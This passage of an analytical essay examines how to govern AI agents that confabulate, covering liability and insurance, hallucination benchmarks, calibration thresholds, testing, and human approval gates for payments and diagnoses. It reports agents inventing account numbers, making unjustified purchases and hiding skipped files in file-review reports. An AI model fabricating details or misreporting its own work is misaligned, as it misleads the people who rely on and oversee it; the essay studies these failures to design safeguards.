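She has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised. She told the agent to pay the plumber, not the stranger, and she got nothing for her money. The bank can reply that authority to pay the plumber implies authority to fill in his account number. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) lists implied authority among the principles that could make an agent's acts count as its user's. The bank can also rely on the exception, because she gave the agent her login. And the bank would deny any error of its own, because it carried out the instruction exactly as received.

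The exception applies to a "person" who received access from the consumer, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither. The bank could answer that she gave her login to the company that runs the agent. If the agent runs on her own computer, the bank could argue instead that she made the payment herself with a tool. Her case is stronger if she never shared her password and the agent used a token that only allowed payments to the plumber, since a payment to anyone else would plainly exceed what she allowed. But the bank could still argue that the token was a means of access she had handed over.

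A wire would leave her worse off. If the order gives the plumber's name with the stranger's account number, Article 4A generally lets the receiving bank rely on the number unless it knows the two don't match. She would then have to recover the $400 from the stranger.

She might also claim against the company that supplied the agent, and Goodwin thinks the real legal risk is in such disputes. No statute settles them, so courts would apply common-law principles to what the user asked for, what the agent understood and what records exist. Visa already requires agent providers to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records, which would make an invented payee easy to prove. Making the provider pay also fits the theory best, because the provider can build a check that compares the payee with the invoice. Most customers could only read every payment before it goes out, which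 is the work they wanted the agent to do.

### Insurance

An insurer can restrict what AI systems do by deciding which losses it will cover. In May 2025 Lloyd's of London began offering insurance against AI errors through the start-up Armilla. PYMNTS reports that the insurance covers court claims against a business when an underperforming AI product harms a customer or someone else.

Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy pays only if performance later falls below what the insurer expected, for example if a chatbot that was right 95% of the time drops to 85%. A single false statement is not enough. The insured company therefore has to be able to show how accurate its system is. An airline whose chatbot was wrong in 5% of its answers from the start would still have to pay a customer like Moffatt itself. This is sensible because it gives the company a reason to reduce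 the errors it already knows about.

Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use optional clauses drafted by the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause applies to bodily injury, property damage and a category that includes defamation, while a narrower one applies only to that last category. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

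An AI exclusion leaves a company to keep AI off the work, buy separate cover or bear the loss, but it sets no safety standard. Because most policies come up for renewal every year, an exclusion is easier to revise than a statute as systems improve. However, an insurer may exclude AI only because it cannot yet estimate the losses, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how often a particular system is wrong. General liability policies also rarely cover purely financial losses, and a company that paid a supplier its AI had invented would probably have to claim on a professional, crime or cyber policy.

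### Where the conditions fail

Money cannot make up for some losses. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes lawsuits over suicides and violent acts in which people had used AI chatbots. A court can compensate a family, and the threat of further claims may lead a developer to change its design. But the court can act only after the harm, and neither remedy helps the person who died. This is a good reason to limit in advance what a therapy chatbot may do, even if its developer would be fully liable.

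The party at fault may also be unable to pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets whose agent could cause $20 million in losses can lose only the $1 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

The banks' terms create the same difficulty for customers, who may have no other savings. Chen, the head of policy at a banking association, told American Banker that she saw a risk of people losing all their funds and not knowing how to get relief. Liability gives these customers a strong reason to be careful, but they can't inspect the model, so they can only watch it closely or stop using it.

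Small losses raise a different problem, because few people will claim them. Suppose a bank's chatbot misstates a fee and costs 10,000 customers $35 each, or $350,000 in total. If one in a hundred notices and gets the money back, the bank pays $3,500, which may be less than the cost of fixing the chatbot. Moffatt claimed C$880 without a lawyer and got a decision fifteen months after the flights, and few people would go through that for $35. A class action would let customers claim together, but under Wells Fargo's agreement of May 2026, most disputes go to arbitration and customers give up class actions. A regulator, or a consumer organisation like the one in Hamm, can act without waiting for customers to sue.

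An agent's false report makes this worse because it delays discovery. Under Regulation E, a consumer's share of an unauthorised loss depends mainly on how soon she reports it. If her agent tells her that the plumber has been paid, she may not learn otherwise until he complains.

### Where liability could replace a restriction

Liability can replace a restriction when a company uses its own system for its own business and the losses are moderate but large enough to be worth claiming. Air Canada had the correct fare rule, Moffatt had a screenshot, and C$650.88 covered the loss. A legislature would gain little by banning chatbots from answering questions about fares. If a company pays its suppliers through an agent and the agent invents an account, the company loses its own money, so liability law is hardly needed unless the loss is large enough to bankrupt the company.

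In therapy and medicine, liability can supplement restrictions but not replace them, because it cannot undo the worst errors. Errors that cost people small sums also need a regulator or a consumer organisation, because those people will rarely sue.

Either restriction or liability could work for outside agents that move customers' money. Under the banks' present terms, customers bear most of the cost when an agent invents a payee, so liability gives the agent's developer little reason to prevent the error, and caps and mandates have to prevent it instead. A rule that made the developer refund any payment outside a recorded mandate would put the cost on the company best able to prevent the error. Banks would then have a weaker case for keeping agents read-only, at least when the developer has enough money or insurance to pay the refunds.

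## Whether safe tasks can be told apart from unsafe ones in advance

A developer that had to refund every payment outside a mandate would still need to decide which payments its agent should make, and anyone who narrows an agent's job faces the same decision. Narrowing the job keeps errors out of dangerous work only if confabulations are concentrated in tasks that people can identify in advance, or if the agent can tell when it is unsure and pass those cases to a person. If confabulations can occur in any task, and the agent is as confident in them as in its correct answers, a cap still limits each loss. But no list of permitted tasks will prevent the losses, so removing the agent looks much more reasonable.

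### Where confabulations come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confabulation to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if everything in the collection is true. Their proof uses the model as a judge of statements. It takes a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and counts the model as accepting a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's errors as a judge then set a minimum for its errors as a writer:

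err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies in the text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A model that judged no better than chance would misjudge half the mixture, so nearly all its own statements on that subject would be false.

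Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that never saw it can only guess. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

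This theory predicts which details within a task are prone to error, but it doesn't sort whole tasks into safe and unsafe ones. A supplier's account number, a bank fee and a returns policy are all arbitrary in the way a birthday is, and almost every task an agent does includes some detail of this kind. A company can list such details in advance and have ordinary software copy them from a record, but it will have much more trouble finding a whole task that contains none.

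Even the list of details would be incomplete. Models are known for inventing references, although the title of a book or article usually appears many times in the training text because authors publicise their work. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike any in that text.

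### Why models guess when they could decline

Developers try to remove these errors in later training, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

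OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

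Access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing. The models that invented account balances after a failed lookup were in the same position.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, an answer that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point.

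Under the same rule, the supplier-payment agent would pay only when it is at least 99.996% sure, because one invented account wipes out the savings on 25,000 payments. To apply that threshold, the agent would have to distinguish between payments it is 99.99% sure of and payments it is 99.999% sure of.

### What a threshold buys

Coverage is the share of cases that an agent handles itself rather than declining, and the error rate among accepted cases is the share of those that it gets wrong. Suppose a calibrated agent, meaning one that is right as often as its confidence implies, reads 1,000 invoices. It is 99% sure of the payee on 600 of them, 90% sure on 250 and 60% sure on 150.

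| Confidence the agent needs before it pays | Coverage | Wrong payments | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 85% | 31 | 3.6% |
| 95% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |

At the strictest setting, staff handle 400 invoices themselves, and the agent still sends six payments to the wrong place.

These figures assume the agent is well calibrated. If it is right only 95% of the time when it is 99% sure, it makes 30 wrong payments at the strictest setting instead of six. Coverage stays at 60%, so the company sees no sign of trouble. Raising the threshold further doesn't help, because the errors are among the payments the agent is most sure of. An underconfident agent does less harm, but it saves staff little work because it passes them easy invoices.

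Pretrained models are often well calibrated, but the later training that makes them useful can make their calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after further training.

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions set stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, the models declined to answer more often, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

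Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple check that doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The percentages in the table are calculated from the article's scores on questions that did not mention a penalty.

| Model | Coverage without the check | Wrong among answers | Coverage with the check | Wrong among answers |
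|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check roughly halved Gemini's error rate but reduced its coverage by 29 points. It helped Claude much less, since Claude had already declined a third of the questions. The check misses errors that a model repeats. Many of the questions were obscure, such as when a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so error rates in ordinary office work are probably lower. But a company that wants very few errors would need a much better signal than this check.

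### How often 2026 models confabulate

Newer models are better at declining questions they can't answer, though they vary a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by declining. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but its hallucination rate was about two-thirds. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly and did not fully answer the other 10%.

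Argon was cautious, but its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

No developer's model is safest on every subject. In April 2026, models from three developers led in the six fields that Artificial Analysis tests. A bank's list of safe subjects for one model may therefore not suit another. The questions are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting errors at work.

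*RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested models on a task closer to real work, copying Indian outpatient prescriptions into a form. GPT-5.6 made up an average of 2.95 entries per run and Claude Opus 5 made up 3.69, including about one medication entry per run for each model. GPT-5.6 filled in about 7% of the fields that the prescription left blank, and Claude Opus 5 about 21%, although these should be the easiest cases for abstention because the model only has to leave them empty. Both models also used the option to abstain on more than a tenth of the fields that were clear to read.

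Which model was safest also depended on which errors mattered most. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries in total. A clinic would presumably care most about the medication entries, while an insurer might also care about the other fields.

In programming, models sometimes recommend packages (ready-made software) that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gave five models about 40,000 prompts each. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was about the same as the best model's in 2024. GPT-5.4-mini also refused 31.51% of the prompts, and when its errors were counted over all replies, including refusals, its rate was the lowest of the five, at 2.15%. Someone who compares models without checking how often they refuse can therefore pick the wrong one.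 Package names are easy to check, though, because software can look each one up in a public register.

The evidence from legal work is less precise. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with invented material in April 2026. It argues that people without a lawyer may get even more of it, because they describe their problems in everyday words and start from common misconceptions, which the model may accept and build on. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. If it is real, the same legal question can be fairly safe when a lawyer asks it but unsafe when someone without a lawyer does, and a list of permitted subjects would not distinguish between the two cases.

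False reports of finished work are the hardest kind of confabulation to link to particular tasks. Reading files is among the most harmless work an agent can do, yet when Smyth and colleagues tested file reviews, agents skipped files and then hid or failed to mention the gap in about 55% of all runs. A confidence threshold is a poor remedy because the agents already had the information they needed in their own logs, which recorded the files they had opened.

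### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, Visa published the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which tests how well AI models choose products for customers. Twenty-two models from 12 developers each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. In one task, a customer wants a new television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to find out through conversation what her budget is, which video formats she needs and whether she plays games. If no product fits, it should not buy. A model passes only if it uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision.

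The models passed 57.2% of runs; the best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. In 54% of the failed runs, the model bought something anyway. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in an unjustified purchase, although some of those products may have suited the customer by chance.

The repeated attempts are more direct evidence of whether safe tasks can be identified in advance. Models passed all three attempts at a task in 34.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, the figure would have been 18.7% (0.572 cubed). If each model always passed or always failed each task, it would have been 57.2%. The actual figure lies between the two, so success is partly predictable.

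Some of this predictability comes from differences between models, which help a company choose a model but not a task. These differences probably don't explain all of it. If all tasks were equally hard, and the models' pass rates were spread evenly around the average over a range as wide as the gap between the worst and best models, three passes in a row would have occurred in about 23% of cases. The actual share was higher, which suggests that models are more reliable at some tasks than at others, as supporters of narrowing need them to be.

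One success is poor evidence of reliability. About 40% of the successful runs came from models that failed the same task on another attempt. A shop owner who let an agent choose televisions unsupervised after seeing it choose the right one once would often be relying on an agent that sometimes fails at that task.

How much a model asks may be a better guide. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The comparison is partly circular, because uncovering requirements is part of passing. A shop can still use it by having software block a purchase until the customer has answered a fixed list of questions, regardless of the agent's confidence.

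The benchmark measures bad purchases in general, whether they come from confabulation, such as assuming a budget the customer never gave, or from carelessness, such as never asking about games. Visa has also not yet tested checkout or payment, where a mandate could stop some errors.

Visa has a commercial interest in the results because it sells services meant to make purchases by agents safer. In its own survey, only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, and Visa says this rises to 61% if Visa secures the transaction. Visa says its benchmark does not show that agents are unready for commerce. A Taiwanese report, udn's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives slightly different results, but the differences are too small to affect the argument. In its figures, 56.6% of runs passed, all three attempts passed in 33% of cases, and 53% of failed runs ended in a purchase.

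### How many clean trials a rare error needs

Instead of relying on the model's confidence, a company can test the agent on the exact task it has in mind. If the agent's error rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. Three clean trials, as in the best cases in Visa's test, are too few for this approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%.

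Showing that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without an error. A company that wanted to allow for one error would need about 47,000, and it would have to decide this before testing, because adding trials until the results look good invalidates the test. Higher-stakes tasks need more trials, and tasks in which one error could ruin a company need more than most companies could run.

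A business that pays 200 suppliers a week would take almost three years to make 30,000 payments. It could reach that number sooner, without risking money, by testing the agent on old invoices whose correct payees the business already knows. If the agent declines 40% of them, the business needs 50,000 invoices, because only those the agent accepts count towards the 30,000.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future work. Thirty thousand invoices from ten suppliers, all in the same ten layouts, test far fewer than 30,000 different situations. Trials can also easily miss rare conditions. Sethi and colleagues' model misreported lookups much more often after some kinds of tool failure than after others. If every lookup works during a company's test, the agent could pass 30,000 trials and fail on the first day that the supplier database malfunctions. Testers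 have to break the tools on purpose to find such errors.

Someone also has to recognise an error when it happens, and the agent's own report can't be relied on for that. Artificial Analysis runs one test, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, that grades agents on the final state of the databases they worked in. Another, for legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. A payments test would similarly have to compare the account that received the money with the one on the invoice.

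### When the model changes

The result of such a test applies only to the model tested, with the instructions and tools it had. When OpenAI replaced o4-mini, accuracy on its factual questions barely changed, but the share of questions the model declined rose from 1% to 52%, so the new model made far fewer errors. A successor that declined fewer questions could make more errors, and a company that checked only accuracy would not notice.

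An update that improves a model overall can still make it worse at one task. Suppose an updated agent starts misreading an invoice layout that turns up once in 5,000 payments. The agent no longer meets a limit of one error in 10,000, but a retest on 1,000 invoices would miss the problem about 82% of the time.

A company can reduce this risk by staying on the old version for as long as the developer offers it, and by rerunning all its old invoices before it switches. Once the invoices and correct payees are on file, repeating the test mostly takes computing time. By the same reasoning, Utah's pilot, which relaxes physicians' review as the number of error-free prescription renewals grows, would have to return to full review after a major change to the model.

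A bank that admits outside agents is in a weaker position because it doesn't choose when they change. Meta could replace the model behind Muse overnight, and the bank would then be relying on tests of an agent its customers no longer used. To admit agents based on tests, banks would need developers to announce each new version before it reaches customers' accounts.

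## Whether human approval can take the place of removal

A bank that cannot test each new version of an outside agent could instead have the customer approve every payment. Approval works the same way whichever model the agent uses, because a person reviews each action before it happens. Supporters claim that it keeps most of the system's benefit, since the agent still prepares each action, and stops its errors, since a person can refuse them. If they are right, a company that can afford a reviewer does not need to remove the system.

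Human approval can take the place of removal only if four conditions are met. The reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the agent, because the agent's summary will repeat whatever the agent made up. She also needs time to look at that evidence and the authority to refuse. Finally, the agent must take exactly the action she approved.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested reviewers by giving them AI advice that contains planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six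 recommendations.

Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got sound advice. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages understate the harm because half of the recommendations were sound. If the doctors did as well as the other group on cases with sound advice, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of cases with flawed advice. Some may have avoided an error by not looking at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell how much the training helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

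Warnings seem to help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). Each rating averaged scores from three other language models, so a mistake that all three shared could have received a green light.

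Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a system made by itself in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw the answers from a system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer only 31 times.

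Whether doctors kept their own answer depended mostly on the citations. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, but the gap is large. A reviewer who checks only the sources an agent has chosen is therefore poorly protected from its errors, even when the sources are real.

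The published figures also suggest that the doctors caught roughly a third of CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those. In the other 61, they had either given up a right answer or been wrong from the start. An approver might do better, because she can refuse a proposal without knowing the right answer, or worse, because she usually sees the agent's proposal before forming her own view.

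Results from pathology vary more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 and corrected a wrong judgment after good advice in only 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting estimates worse. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations and pathologists were misled into adopting its error in only 12.

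The lung pathologists could compare the AI's answer with the tissue itself. People who approve an AI's output need this kind of independent evidence, but it is not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced 45.5%, even though they could all see the images. The early run of correct suggestions may have encouraged the misplaced trust that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

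Doctors may defer less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes were similar whether or not the chatbot had assisted. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

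### When a reviewer adds something

Results from experiments outside medicine are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In a bird identification test, where people were better than the AI, people with AI did better than either alone.

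Later trials in medicine have mostly had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials, the latest from 2026, in which doctors with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors with CORA also scored 82.6%, below the 87.5% that CORA would have scored alone on the same questions.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for some high-stakes tasks. A reviewer who rejects several correct payments but stops one ruinous one lowers the average and still saves the company. She is also likely to be better than the agent at some checks, such as reading the account number on a supplier's invoice, which a model that failed to read the invoice can only guess. Human approval is more promising for errors of that kind than for diagnoses, where the system may be more accurate than its reviewer.

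### Invented citations in court

Legal filings have been a kind of public test of human approval. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents. She can check it against case databases, which give her evidence independent of any AI system, and delete anything she likes. The court then receives exactly the document she signed. The only one of the four conditions in doubt is whether she has enough time to check the filing.

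Courts still find invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US cases. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

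Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, cannot show how often lawyers miss an invented citation, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than the number of cases, the error rate per AI-assisted filing fell. The database also omits invented citations that no one noticed, and Charlotin warns that it does not track all fake citations. It does show that hundreds of lawyers filed false material even though they had the duty and the means to check it.

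Some lawyers had AI check their work instead of checking it themselves. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Other lawyers may not have realised there was anything to check. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent, which the newspaper understood to have come from an AI answer in an internet search (guestposter, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

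Training has not reliably solved this problem either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the lawyer was told that the quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500.

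A search for the case names would not have caught that error, because the cases were real. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in US filings, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescribed cases and 20% false quotations. Software can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

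Courts have responded unevenly. In US cases where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, by Vaquill's count. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. In the trademark case, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost because someone else had skipped a check. Canadian courts have been milder. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of cases there ended with a warning or no recorded sanction, though most involved people without a lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida's Supreme Court now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

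These cases came to light because other people check a court filing after it is submitted. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up the citations, and the judge can look them up too. When a manager approves a payment to an invented account, no opposing party checks it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than not requiring one. He examined 41 policies and found that they generally rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. The requirement then makes the algorithm look safe. An agency that could not defend letting software cut someone's benefits can defend letting software advise an official, even if the official nearly always agrees. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame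 instead of the people who chose and built the system.

This argument supports removing systems that confabulate from high-stakes tasks. If a company would not let an agent pay suppliers alone because the agent invents account numbers, adding a reviewer who misses most of the invented numbers should not change the company's mind. Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review before adopting the system.

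The best reply is that oversight varies in quality and that removing a system can also lead to errors. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were wrong more often without CORA than with it, so removing it would have protected them from its errors but led them to make more of their own. Reviewers who have the right evidence can also do well, as the lung pathologists did. On this view, Green has shown that companies and agencies should test their reviewers, not that they should remove the system.

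I find no reason in the evidence to reject either half of that exchange.

A company can run such a test cheaply by adding invoices with wrong account numbers to the approver's queue, holding back any payment on them, and counting how many she stops. If she stops all 20, the company can be 95% confident that she would miss fewer than about 14% of similar errors. A company that has never run such a test has little basis for claiming that its approval step catches errors.

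The OCC, the US bank regulator, accepts part of Green's criticism in its guide for examiners. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC does not count a person who just clicks "approve" as real oversight. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does. That list covers most of the conditions for a working gate, but omits the requirement that the bank then carry out exactly what the reviewer approved.

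### Stronger gates

Approval protects little if the agent can change the payment afterwards. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that it no longer applies if any of these changes. They are also extending to agents an old accounting rule that no one person may request, approve and execute the same payment. An agent that can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money breaks that rule.

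Neither measure helps if the approver accepts a false account number in the first place. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, addresses this by requiring independent systems to confirm the facts behind an action. The agent may plan as it likes but has no power to carry out the actions that an organisation has designated as high-risk. To get one done, it goes through these steps:

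1. The agent declares the action to a central program, which issues a random identifier for that request and lists the facts that need confirming.
2. The agent asks the system of record for each fact. Each system checks its own records and returns a confirmation with a digital signature, which covers the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The central program checks that every confirmation is present, genuine, current and tied to this request. It then applies fixed rules to the confirmed facts and refuses unless they allow the action.
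4. If they do, the program carries out the action itself or issues a permission limited to that action, and records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The agent cannot forge a confirmation because it lacks the keys the other systems use to sign them. For a prescription of a controlled drug, the confirmations would come from the patient's record, a check for drug interactions and the register of prescribers' licences. If the agent falsely reported that it had checked for interactions, the prescription would still be blocked.

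Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept but no trial, and acknowledges several limits. A signature proves that a system confirmed something, but the system may be wrong. A fact can also change between the check and the action. The design can't detect whether the agent's request matches what its user wanted, so Salfeld-Nebgen suggests human review for unusual requests. Collecting several confirmations takes time and engineering work, which may be too much for routine actions.

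### One invoice through two gates

Suppose a company owes Calder Joinery $8,400 for desks. The invoice is a poor scan, so the agent that prepares payments cannot read the bank details. It makes up an account number ending in 4471, but Calder's real account ends in 2093.

With a weak gate, the finance manager gets a message asking her to approve a payment of $8,400 to Calder Joinery for desks. It gives an account ending in 4471 and says "bank details checked". She remembers the desks, the amount is right, and thirty more requests are waiting. The screen shows nothing she can compare the account number with, so she approves. If the account exists, a stranger receives the money. If it doesn't, the payment fails, and the agent, which still has the payment credentials and her approval, may make up another account number and try again.

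With a strong gate, the agent has no payment credentials. It submits a request with the payee, the amount and the account ending in 4471. The payment software requires the purchasing system to confirm that Calder delivered $8,400 worth of desks, and the supplier register to confirm that the account is Calder's. The purchasing system confirms the delivery, but the register lists Calder's account as ending in 2093, so the software rejects the payment before the manager sees it.

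The agent can then look up the registered account and submit a new request, which both systems confirm. The manager sees the delivery record and the registered account beside the request. Her approval covers one payment of $8,400 to that account, and the software rejects any other payment. Her review is still useful because she may know that half of the desks arrived broken.

The strong gate works because the company already had Calder's account number on file. If Calder were a new supplier and the agent could add it to the register, the agent would enter the invented number, and checking against the register would not catch it. The company would have to stop the agent from adding suppliers and have an employee phone Calder, using a number the agent had not supplied. Some high-stakes tasks have no such register. For example, no database holds the correct diagnosis for a new patient, so a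 hospital that relies on approval depends on the doctor to catch the error.

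## What restrictions cost in usefulness and where the balance falls

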